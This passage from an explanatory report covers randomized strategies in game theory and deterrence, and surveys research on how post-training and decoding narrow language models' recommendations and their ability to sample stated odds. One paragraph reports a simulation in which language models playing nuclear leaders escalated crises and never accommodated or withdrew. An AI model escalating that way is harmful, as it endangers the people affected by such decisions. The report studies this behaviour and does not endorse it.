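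A computer can find the best mix to announce fairly easily. Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a method in 2006 that considers the follower's possible actions one at a time. For each action, it searches the odds that would make that action the follower's best response and finds the ones that are best for the leader. It then picks the best of these results. Each of these searches is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. Conitzer notes that nobody knows a comparably fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium in two-player games that are not zero-sum.

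### Private randomness can destroy trust

Hidden draws help the inspector, but in some games they leave both sides worse off. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes an investment offered by Bob's robot. Alice can lend Bob \$100,000 or walk away, in which case neither gains anything. If she lends the money and the robot cooperates, each makes \$20,000, but if it defects, Bob keeps her money. Without more information, Alice expects the robot to defect, so she walks away.

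Now suppose Alice can pay \$2,000 to analyse the robot before deciding. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) considered the case where the analysis reveals exactly what the robot will do. In that case, there is an equilibrium in which Alice and Bob both expect to profit, although Alice sometimes trusts without checking and Bob sometimes sends a robot that defects.

If the robot makes a private random draw, Alice's analysis reveals only the odds of the draw. Bob is tempted to replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, since Alice would still lend to it. By the same reasoning, he can go down to about 83 percent, where Alice only just breaks even by lending. She then has no profit to cover the cost of the analysis, so she doesn't do it, and in the only equilibrium, she walks away.

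Kovařík and colleagues found that cooperation can return if Alice can also choose to trust Bob partially, which brings less profit but gives him less to steal. Bob then has to keep the robot's cooperation rate at about 88 percent, because Alice would switch to partial trust if it were lower. This leaves enough profit to pay for the analysis if the analysis is cheap.

### Predictability and deterrence

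The same questions arise in crises between states, where misjudging the other side can be dangerous. One argument for predictability is that a threat works only if the response depends on what the other side does. In Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?* (2017), the game theorist Sandeep Baliga compares an unpredictable leader to an employer who pays at random. Workers have no reason to work harder if their pay doesn't depend on it, just as a state has no reason to hold back if it may be attacked either way.

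Unpredictability can also make rivals increasingly afraid of each other. Suppose a country would lose 10 points if it were attacked first, 4 if it attacked first, and none if neither side attacked. It does better to attack if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 40 percent. If a rival suspects that the country is close to that threshold, the rival has more reason to attack, which gives the country more reason to fear the rival. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether this "multiplier" effect could lead two rational players to attack. If each side could reliably foresee that the other would wait, neither would have a reason to strike first.

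*The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2020) argues from history that leaders who try to seem irrational usually fail to get what they want. In 1969 Richard Nixon secretly put some US nuclear forces on alert, hoping to alarm the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to negotiate. Soviet officials noticed the activity but did not know its purpose, and they did not change their policy. Nikita Khrushchev's threats over Berlin were clearer, but Western leaders did not believe he would deliberately start a nuclear war. Even a believable threat can fail if the target doubts that giving in will end it. Seitz and Talmadge suggest that this doubt contributed to US decisions to attack Libya in 1986 and Iraq in 2003, though they acknowledge that the United States was also far stronger than either country.

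Schelling agreed that threats should depend on the other side's behavior, but he thought chance could make them more effective. A passenger in a rowing boat who says "Row, or I'll tip us both into the water" is hard to believe, since he would drown too. If he starts rocking the boat, he creates a real risk that neither of them fully controls, and the other passenger can end it by rowing. Schelling thought limited wars could work the same way, because each step makes a nuclear war somewhat more likely even if neither government would choose one. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* builds on this idea with a formal model in which conventional forces affect both the balance of power and the risk of nuclear war.

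Chance also makes a threat cheaper if it fails. Suppose a country gains 1 by defying a threat that its rival doesn't carry out and loses $X$ if the rival does. It should comply if the probability of punishment is above

$$\frac{1}{1+X}.$$

With $X=9$, any probability above 10 percent is enough. Suppose the threatening side gains 1 if the other complies and loses 9 if it has to carry out the punishment, and there is a 20 percent chance that the threat fails because of a misunderstanding. Threatening certain punishment is then worth $0.8-0.2\times9=-1$, which is worse than making no threat. Threatening an 11 percent chance of punishment is worth about 0.60. This assumes that a smaller threat is no more likely to fail, which Schelling recognized was a special case. If some opponents are harder to deter than others, lowering the probability of punishment will deter fewer of them.

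Schelling's ideal version was a box with a roulette wheel that might start a war on any day until the other side complied, at odds both sides knew. Like the inspector's policy, it commits to known odds while leaving the result of each draw unknown in advance. This does not justify merely erratic behavior by a leader.

Being believed does not always prevent escalation either. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Conflict escalated faster when both sides had high credibility, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. The models were playing one particular game in which every match produced a winner, so the results are weak evidence about human governments. But they suggest that predictability may not steady a crisis if each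 side expects the other to escalate.

### A test for whether predictability matters

A principal has a reason to be unpredictable if letting the opponent read the recommendation before acting would lower her payoff and another available action would then do better. If the burglar reads that the guard will watch the left door, he goes to the right door, and she would do better to watch that one. By contrast, a patient loses nothing if someone reads his prescription, and two people trying to meet would benefit from reading each other's plans.

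The second question matters because a leak can do harm even when changing the action would not help. Suppose a dishonest seller learns that the collector will bid \$100 for the lamp and enters a fake bid of \$99. The collector's gain falls to \$1, but no other bid would do better against the fake one. She could keep her bid secret, or commit beforehand to a lower one that the seller would have to take into account. In a zero-sum game, however, if no other action would do better than a player's own against the opponent's best response, the two actions form a Nash equilibrium and no mix of actions can guarantee the player more.

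The size of the loss matters too. Suppose a builder's chatbot recommends a bid that would win a contract and earn her \$15,000, unless a rival predicts the bid and undercuts it. If there is a 40 percent chance of that, being predictable costs her \$6,000 on average. Varying her bids is worthwhile only if it saves more than she loses by missing contracts or winning them at too low a price.

The test can miss gains from commitment. If the chatbot tells the inspector to skip this week's visit, the restaurant learns nothing new by reading the advice, and her payoff stays at 1. But she could get almost 2.5 by publicly committing to the right odds of visiting. When the other party's behavior depends on what they expect, the principal should also ask what they would do if they knew her policy and believed she would keep to it.

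## Does post-training narrow what models recommend?

The best way to find out whether post-training narrows what a model recommends is to count how often it recommends each option, but few researchers have done this. Most have had a model answer one prompt many times and measured how much the texts differ, which is weaker evidence about what someone following the model's advice would do.

### Early evidence from summaries

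Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained LLaMA, a model with seven billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. They used supervised fine-tuning first and then RLHF. The model from each stage wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, and three scores measured how varied the summaries of a post were:

- The wording score counts distinct words and short word sequences, with a correction for length.
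- The meaning score relies on a second model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It is 0 if all the texts are equivalent and rises as they move apart.
- The contradiction score relies on a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. It rises as contradictions become more common.

After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after supervised fine-tuning alone, but the contradiction score did not change meaningfully. That matters for the guard because only this score is designed to detect when two recommendations conflict.

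The result was narrower than its later reputation suggests. Kirk and colleagues did not compare the fine-tuned or RLHF models with the base model, so they could not tell how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed. They also found no meaningful differences in diversity among models trained to follow general instructions, possibly because the diversity scores work best on short texts. Strengthening RLHF's usual penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model, an obvious remedy, reduced variety further.

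O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) then looked at each step of post-training separately in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. They distinguished variety in the model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished texts, and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently.

### Which stage removes the variety

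The Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues is the most complete account so far. Olmo's developers published copies of the model from every stage of training, so researchers could see at which stage variety disappears. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of these copies, all with seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included math, code, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt.

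The copies belong to three lines. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked examples written by just two other models. Instruct models answer directly and were trained on a broader set of sources. The six RL-Zero models come from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO.

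The table shows how each stage changed the meaning score, as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Preference tuning is therefore not the only stage responsible for the loss. In the Think line, nearly all of it came earlier, when the model learned to imitate two teachers. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines to their training data, but the lines also had different starting points. The Instruct line started from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning, rather than from the base model. That Think model had already lost 62 percent of its variety, and the Instruct line's broader data brought some of it back. The 38 percent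 in the table is the loss that remained.

A fourth measure, the Vendi score, converts the meaning score's comparisons into an effective number of different answers. For 16 answers, it ranges from 1 if all are identical to 16 if all are completely unrelated. The base model averaged about 3.4, and the finished Think and Instruct models averaged about 1.8. On PRISM, a set of questions about contested topics, the score fell from 4.6 to 1.6 in both lines. Since the Vendi score uses the same comparisons as the meaning score, it does not independently confirm the loss.

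The other two scores show much less narrowing. As in the stories described earlier, post-trained models often used more varied wording to express more similar content. The contradiction score is 0 when the answers imply one another, 1 when they are unrelated, and above 1 when they contradict one another on balance. Averaged over the 12 tasks where it applies, it was 1.03 for the base model, 0.93 for Think and 0.86 for Instruct. On the contested topics, Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was taking different positions or was incoherent.

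The RL-Zero models kept their variety, but their answers were much less reliable. They solved between 50 and 61 percent of grade-school math problems, while the Think model solved 93 percent and the Instruct model 80 percent.

### Switching off the visible reasoning

Long reasoning might itself make answers more alike, by leading the model to the same conclusion every time. If so, a user could get the variety back by asking for an answer without the reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by giving the Think models an empty, already closed reasoning section, so they had to answer at once.

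The meaning score fell or barely changed on 12 of the 15 tasks. Accuracy dropped by 18 percentage points on the grade-school problems and by 32 on geometry. The paper concludes that the loss of variety lies in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and that turning off reasoning never restores it.

The three summarization tasks are exceptions. Without reasoning, the meaning score for Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. But the summaries also got worse. A judge model preferred 38 percent of the Think model's summaries to the reference summaries with reasoning, but only 12.5 percent without it. At least some of the recovered variety probably came from bad summaries.

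### Losing variety or losing mistakes

This suggests a more general objection, which is that reducing variety can be entirely beneficial. If a base model gives four different answers to an arithmetic problem, at least three are wrong, and training that removes the wrong answers also reduces variety.

To measure how much of the loss came from removing mistakes, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks where a program can check the answers and calculated the meaning score for all answers and then for correct answers only. If training had only removed mistakes, the score for correct answers would not have fallen. The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. The last column divides the fall among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

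| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
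| Harder programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The objection is nearly right for HumanEval and mostly wrong for the rest. The HumanEval figure is the least certain, because the base model solved those problems in fewer than 2 percent of attempts, leaving few correct programs to compare. The paper's text puts the share for MBPP at only 38 percent, but its published scores do not support that figure.

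The narrowing among correct answers can make voting less effective. Voting is a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and keeping the most frequent one, and it works only if the samples differ. An RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning both solved about 49 percent of the algebra problems on the first try. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting over 16 samples raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 points for the Think model.

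Still, correct solutions to an algebra problem all end in the same number, so a model that has lost variety among them recommends the same answer as before. For questions with one right answer, such as which drug cures more patients, this kind of narrowing does not hurt the principal.

The guard's question is different, because neither site is a wrong answer. She should cover site A on three nights in four and site B on the rest, so "cover B" is sometimes the right advice. A program that checked one answer at a time could not tell an advisor that mixes correctly from one that always recommends A. The mistake would show up only in how often each answer appears, so the defense that training removes mistakes does not apply here.

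Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for advice on 1,280 situations that people had described on Reddit, in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*. A judge model sorted the replies by approach, such as comforting, challenging or neutral and practical. Between 91 and 99.8 percent of the models' replies were comforting in a constructive way, compared with 46 percent of the replies people had written. In Olmo 3, the share of such replies rose from 27 percent in the base model to 70 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 78 percent after DPO, and was 74 percent in the final model.

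These figures compare replies to different people's problems, not repeated replies to one person. They show that someone could guess a model's general approach without reading the question, but not that anyone could guess which action it would recommend.

Kumar and colleagues also found support for the objection. When they trained the finished Olmo model to imitate human replies, its approaches became as varied as people's, but many of the new replies were cynical or encouraged people to avoid their problems. Raters with experience of giving advice ranked the new replies above the original model's only about a quarter of the time. But the original model had also lost some good advice. In six attempts, it produced at least one constructive challenge in only 8 percent of the cases where that was the right approach, compared with 97 percent for support.

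### Counting choices

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured choices instead of texts. They asked GPT-4o to pick one option according to stated probabilities, repeated the request 200 times, and counted the picks.

| Requested probabilities | What GPT-4o returned |
|---|---|
| A 70%, B 30% | A every time |
| 50%, 30% and 20% | The first option 98% of the time |
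| 1 or 5 with equal chance, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 every time |
| 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% | The first option every time |
| 1 to 5 with equal chance | One number 94% of the time |

When Jang and colleagues swapped the odds in the first request to 30 percent A and 70 percent B, the model returned B every time. The instruction did affect the output, but the model responded as if the odds were a request for the more likely option.

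Raising the temperature would not have fixed this. On some requests, the model gave its top answer such a high probability that restoring a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, far above the software's maximum of 2.

To compare models, Jang and colleagues used total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that would have to move from some options to others to turn the actual frequencies into the requested ones:

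$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

A model that always answers A when asked for a 70/30 split has an error of 0.30. Strategies with the same error can differ in exploitability. If a guard should cover site A 75 percent of the time, always covering A and tossing a fair coin both have an error of 0.25, but the coin toss is three times as exploitable.

### How the error grows with training

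Jang and colleagues then tested smaller models whose base versions are public, using five requests of the same kind. The average error rose after post-training in all three families they compared, from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, so RLHF cannot be the only cause.

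In OLMo-2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, the error grew at each stage. Qwen2.5 made it possible to test whether any additional training would increase the error, because its developers had continued pretraining one copy of the base model on trillions of non-instruction tokens.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 0.24 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 0.32 |
| after DPO | 0.41 |
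| after reinforcement learning | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 base | 0.20 |
| with more pretraining | 0.17 |
| with post-training instead | 0.54 |

More pretraining did no harm, so the problem seems to come from training models to follow instructions, and not from training in general.

One weakness of these comparisons is that the base models and the post-trained models received different prompts. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so Jang and colleagues showed them three worked examples first. A further experiment removed this difference. They subtracted the base model's weights from the post-trained model's, which left only the change that post-training had made, and then added a fraction $\alpha$ of that change back to the base model:

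$$\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the base model, and $\alpha=1$ gives the post-trained one. Every version got the same prompt. In Qwen2.5, the error was 0.20 at $\alpha=0$, 0.29 at 0.5 and 0.46 at 1. At 1.25, which exaggerates the effect of post-training, it reached 0.52. The change from supervised fine-tuning in OLMo-2 had a similar but smaller effect.

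For the guard's purposes, this is better evidence than any similarity score because it counts choices and links the error to the change in weights. However, the comparisons covered only models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each stage of OLMo-2 built on the one before, so we cannot tell from the results what DPO or reinforcement learning would have done alone. The base models were not good at randomizing either, and all three failed on the two harder five-option requests. In an exception to the pattern, Llama's error on the 70/30 request fell from 0.15 to 0.02 after post-training.

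### Describing odds without following them

GPT-4o could give accurate probabilities when asked, but its individual picks did not follow them. Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that asked for one pick at a time, including some that told the model about its bias, showed it 20 well-mixed examples or had it reason step by step. The average error was at least 0.43 for all eight. It was 0.03 when they asked for a list of 20 picks in one reply or for the probabilities themselves.

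One of the eight prompts required GPT-4o to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose an option. For the 70/30 request, any number below 0.7 meant A. GPT-4o followed this procedure correctly but failed to vary its numbers enough. They all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A every time.

The lists of 20 had the right proportions but were not random. GPT-4o wrote almost the same sequence each time, and for a fair coin it mostly alternated heads and tails. A guard could ask for a 20-night schedule and get one that covers each door on half the nights, but a burglar who made the same request would get nearly the same schedule.

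The low error for stated probabilities was easy to achieve, because the requests included the odds and the model only had to repeat them. In a harder test, GPT-4o had to estimate how Americans had answered 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. In one version, it answered each question 100 times, each time in the role of a person with a different age, income, political party and other traits. The resulting distribution had an average error of 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the model estimated the distribution in one reply. Jang and colleagues also put some questions to the same simulated person 50 times, and in 57 percent of cases all 50 answers were identical.

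Both tests show that a model can have usable information about a distribution that its individual answers do not reflect. Neither test required the model to work out which odds would be best against an opponent.

The problem also varies widely between models. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 all 200 times, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, only 11 percent of the time. On the five standard requests, GPT-5.4's average error was 0.29, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o. Some of that difference may reflect a real improvement, but even on a fair coin flip, which should have been easy, GPT-5.4 had an error of about 0.20, or a split of roughly 70 to 30.

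### Asking for the other answer

If a chatbot always recommends site A, the guard could toss a coin and, when it favors B, tell the chatbot to plan for B. This works only if the chatbot can still follow that instruction. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) examined whether post-training can weaken this ability, which they call steerability.

Dierking and colleagues used questions that describe an everyday decision and offer two reasonable actions, each reflecting one side of a cultural value. For example, one action might put the individual first and the other the group. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side and tested them on questions that were not in the training data. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on almost every question, even when the base model had leaned the other way.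 The researchers call this default collapse.

With more training, the models also became worse at following explicit instructions to take the other side. They chose the trained action whichever side the prompt told them to follow. This also happened with RLHF and DPO, and it was worse when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weaker. The models could follow these instructions until later in training when they answered in their own words. Some could still argue for the other side after they had stopped selecting its action from a list.

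A model might fail in this way because it does not comply with the instruction, or because it can no longer tell which action the instruction calls for. Dierking and colleagues tested the second possibility by asking the models which of the two actions expressed a given side. The models also got this wrong on most of the questions where steering failed. Llama's final versions scored near zero on both tests. A little further training on the identification questions alone raised both scores above 90 percent, and the models mostly kept their trained preference. The improvement may be partly due to the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt.

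This study records which action a model favors, but not how often the model would choose it. Each question counts toward the action with the higher probability, so a 51 to 49 split counts the same as a 99 to 1 split. The training was also deliberately one-sided, whereas developers of commercial models combine many goals and sources of data. The experiments show that strong training toward one answer can make the alternative hard to obtain even on request, but they do not show how far this has happened in the chatbots people use.

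## Why do preference tuning and decoding concentrate the answers?

Training and decoding can each turn a model's mild preference into near-certainty. Training can change the probabilities the model assigns to words, and the decoding software can sharpen them further before it picks one.

### The target of preference tuning

RLHF makes high-scoring answers more likely. Doing only this would push the model towards a single answer, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, the reference model. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the reference model's probability of giving answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the new model's probability, and $r(y)$ the reward. Training then tries to maximize

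$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

To find the best $\pi$, define

$$G(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting $G$ into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $G$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi=G$. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

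Suppose the guard's chatbot recommends site A with probability 0.6 and site B with probability 0.4 before preference tuning. The formula gives these results:

| Reward | $\beta$ | A after tuning | B after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | any | 60% | 40% |
| A ahead by 0.1 | 0.05 | 92% | 8% |
| A ahead by 0.1 | 0.01 | 99.997% | 0.003% |
| B ahead by 0.1 | 0.05 | 17% | 83% |

In reward modeling, the chance that a rater prefers an answer with lead $d$ is usually assumed to be $1/(1+e^{-d})$, so a lead of 0.1 means that raters prefer A in only 52.5 percent of comparisons.

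The guard wants her chatbot to recommend A 75 percent of the time. At $\beta=0.01$, the reward for A must exceed the reward for B by 0.007, and an error of 0.02 in A's favor would raise the share to 96 percent. A perfectly accurate reward would not solve the problem either. If the burglar plays his equilibrium strategy, the guard's expected loss is the same at both sites. A reward based on that loss would be equal for A and B, so the chatbot would still recommend A 60 percent of the time. A burglar who learned this would go to A every night, and the guard would lose 1.2 on average instead of 0.75.

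### Concentration without any training error

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the same formula to argue that variety can be lost even with good data and sound optimization, because the objective itself often has a concentrated solution. If two answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward lead of 0.1 makes one answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, as they are for two correct answers to a mathematics problem, the answers keep their original odds relative to each other. A correct answer that starts out rarer than another therefore stays just as rare relative to it, even if $\beta$ is lowered.

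GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model to reply with either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model eventually produced only one number, usually 1, which the original model had favored. The formula predicts less collapse than this, since equal rewards should have preserved the original odds. One likely reason is that training reinforces the correct answers the model produces, so the answer it already favors gets more reinforcement and its lead grows. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the pressure to collapse to maximizing expected reward, and argues that a KL penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning.

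*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse only in the sense that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. This is compatible with the conclusion here, because that probability can be tiny. In the third row of the table, B still has a probability of 0.003 percent, so the guard would hear it about once in 90 years.

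The formula describes the endpoint that training moves toward, but real training may stop well before reaching it. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the final reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3's Think and Instruct lines had no KL penalty, yet variety changed only slightly in both. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why variety tends to fall than for predicting how much a particular model will lose.

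### One reward for people who disagree

Raters often disagree, but a standard reward model gives each answer a single score. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what this does to a minority view. If a share $p$ of raters prefers A to B, the best model under RLHF or DPO gives A and B the odds

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

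They report that developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. For a reference model with no preference between the two answers, the probability of A becomes:

| Raters who prefer A | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

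Some of this sharpening may be useful. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed with one another 37 percent of the time, and much of that disagreement may have been random error, which following the majority would remove. But if the raters have different goals or know different things, following the majority also removes real disagreement.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the model almost entirely ignores minority preferences. Without a KL penalty, a 51 percent majority would make the model always give the majority's answer. With the penalty, the model also inherits the reference model's preferences, even if the reward represents the raters perfectly. If the reference model favors A by 99 to 1 and 80 percent of raters prefer B, the tuned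 model still picks A 96 percent of the time at $\beta=1$, where the reward does not exaggerate the majority.

Lopsided reference models seem to be common. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two models and found that one response in a pair was usually far more likely than the other. They suspect that length is part of the reason, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks with every token. This makes the finding less worrying for the guard, because the responses recommending B may be quite likely in total even if each long one is very unlikely.

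### Raters prefer typical text

Ties between answers should preserve the reference model's odds, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that human taste breaks them. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. If raters add a bonus of $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for typical text, then among equally useful answers the best model is

$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

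Any positive $\alpha$ makes the most likely answer even more likely. A 60/40 split becomes 69/31 when $\alpha = \beta$ and 92/8 when $\alpha = 5\beta$.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this bias in 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a data set of human ratings. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

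This is good evidence that ratings favor typical text, but weaker evidence about how much variety the bias removes. Typical text may also be clearer, which is a benefit that a correctness rating can miss. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response, so putting 0.57 into it would not give a reliable prediction. A preference for familiar wording narrows the guard's advice only if one site's recommendation tends to sound more familiar than the other's.

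### Learning from a few teachers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, with no reward whose preferences it could exaggerate. With enough data and training, the model should reproduce whatever variety the examples contain. If two teacher models wrote all the examples and usually approach a problem the same way, a student that imitates them well will usually take that approach too.

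This fits the early loss of variety in Olmo 3's Think line, whose two teachers were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Retraining on the Instruct line's broader data then recovered a median of 40 percent of the lost variety across tasks. But Karouzos and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the number of teachers. The new data also left out the reasoning and covered different skills, and retraining a collapsed model may have its own effects.

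Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, provide stronger evidence that the data matter more than the method. They measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divided this by the rate in the target human data. Ratios above 1 mean the model's answers vary too little, and ratios below 1 mean they vary too much. On questions from three large social surveys, three of four small post-trained models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough fine-tuning on people's answers, all four were close to 1. On programming problems, where they compared program structure instead of exact matches, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1.

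They also proved that the gap between the two matching rates is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, for example, the gap is at most 0.1. Fine-tuning on too little data can leave a model with too much or too little variety, but a model that has learned the human distribution well must have close to the right amount.

A correct matching rate would not be enough for the guard, though. Covering A three nights in four gives the same rate as covering B three nights in four, but she would lose up to 2.25 a night with the second strategy.

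### Pushing down rejected answers

DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF, but Ma, Shi and colleagues argue in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) that DPO concentrates too much on the rejected response in each pair. The training signal for each response is inversely proportional to its probability. In an example from *AdaDPO* (2026), the preferred response has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, so the signal on the rejected one is five times as strong. This difference depends on the scale, though, and the two signals are equally strong in terms of log-probabilities.

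A more direct explanation looks at where the lost probability goes. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the software exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to get probabilities. Suppose that at some point in a rejected response, three words were possible, with probabilities of 60, 38 and 2 percent, and the response used the third. A training step that makes this word less likely lowers its logit and raises the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so the favorite gains most. With steps of size 1, the probabilities change as follows:

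| Steps | First word | Second word | Rejected word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 1 | 66% | 34% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 95% | 5% | almost 0 |

The second word has nearly disappeared, even though no rater compared it with the first. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. The example exaggerates the effect because DPO pushes less as the gap between the two responses grows. The upward push on the preferred response also cancels the effect where the two responses first differ. After that point, the cancellation is no longer exact because the preceding text differs.

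Ren and Sutherland used the squeezing effect to explain why running DPO for too long on responses the model did not write can make even the preferred responses less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that most responses lost probability much faster under DPO than under supervised fine-tuning at the same learning rate. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that lowering the probability of rejected responses is usually useful and becomes harmful mainly when they are already very unlikely.

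Preference tuning can also shift probability to an answer with the opposite meaning. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) showed that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. For someone relying on a model's advice, this would be worse than losing a variation in wording.

These studies explain how DPO can narrow a model's answers, but DPO doesn't always have this effect. In the Think line, which had little variety left before DPO, it slightly increased variety on three mathematics and coding tasks.

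### Chat templates

Chat systems format every conversation with a fixed template, which uses special markers to show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Post-training uses the same markers, so they may prompt the model to answer in the style it learned there. Zhang et al. and Karouzos et al. both list templates among the causes of collapse, citing Yun et al. (2025).

Templates cannot be the whole explanation, because the errors Jang and colleagues measured grew as the weights changed more, even when the prompt stayed the same.

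### How decoding changes a 70/30 split

Decoding can concentrate the answers further, even if training has left the odds alone. Temperature divides every logit by $T$, so it also divides the gap between two logits. A 70/30 split corresponds to a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, and the chance of choosing A is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.85/T}}.$$

| Setting | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 60% | 40% |
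| Temperature 1, with or without top-p at 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
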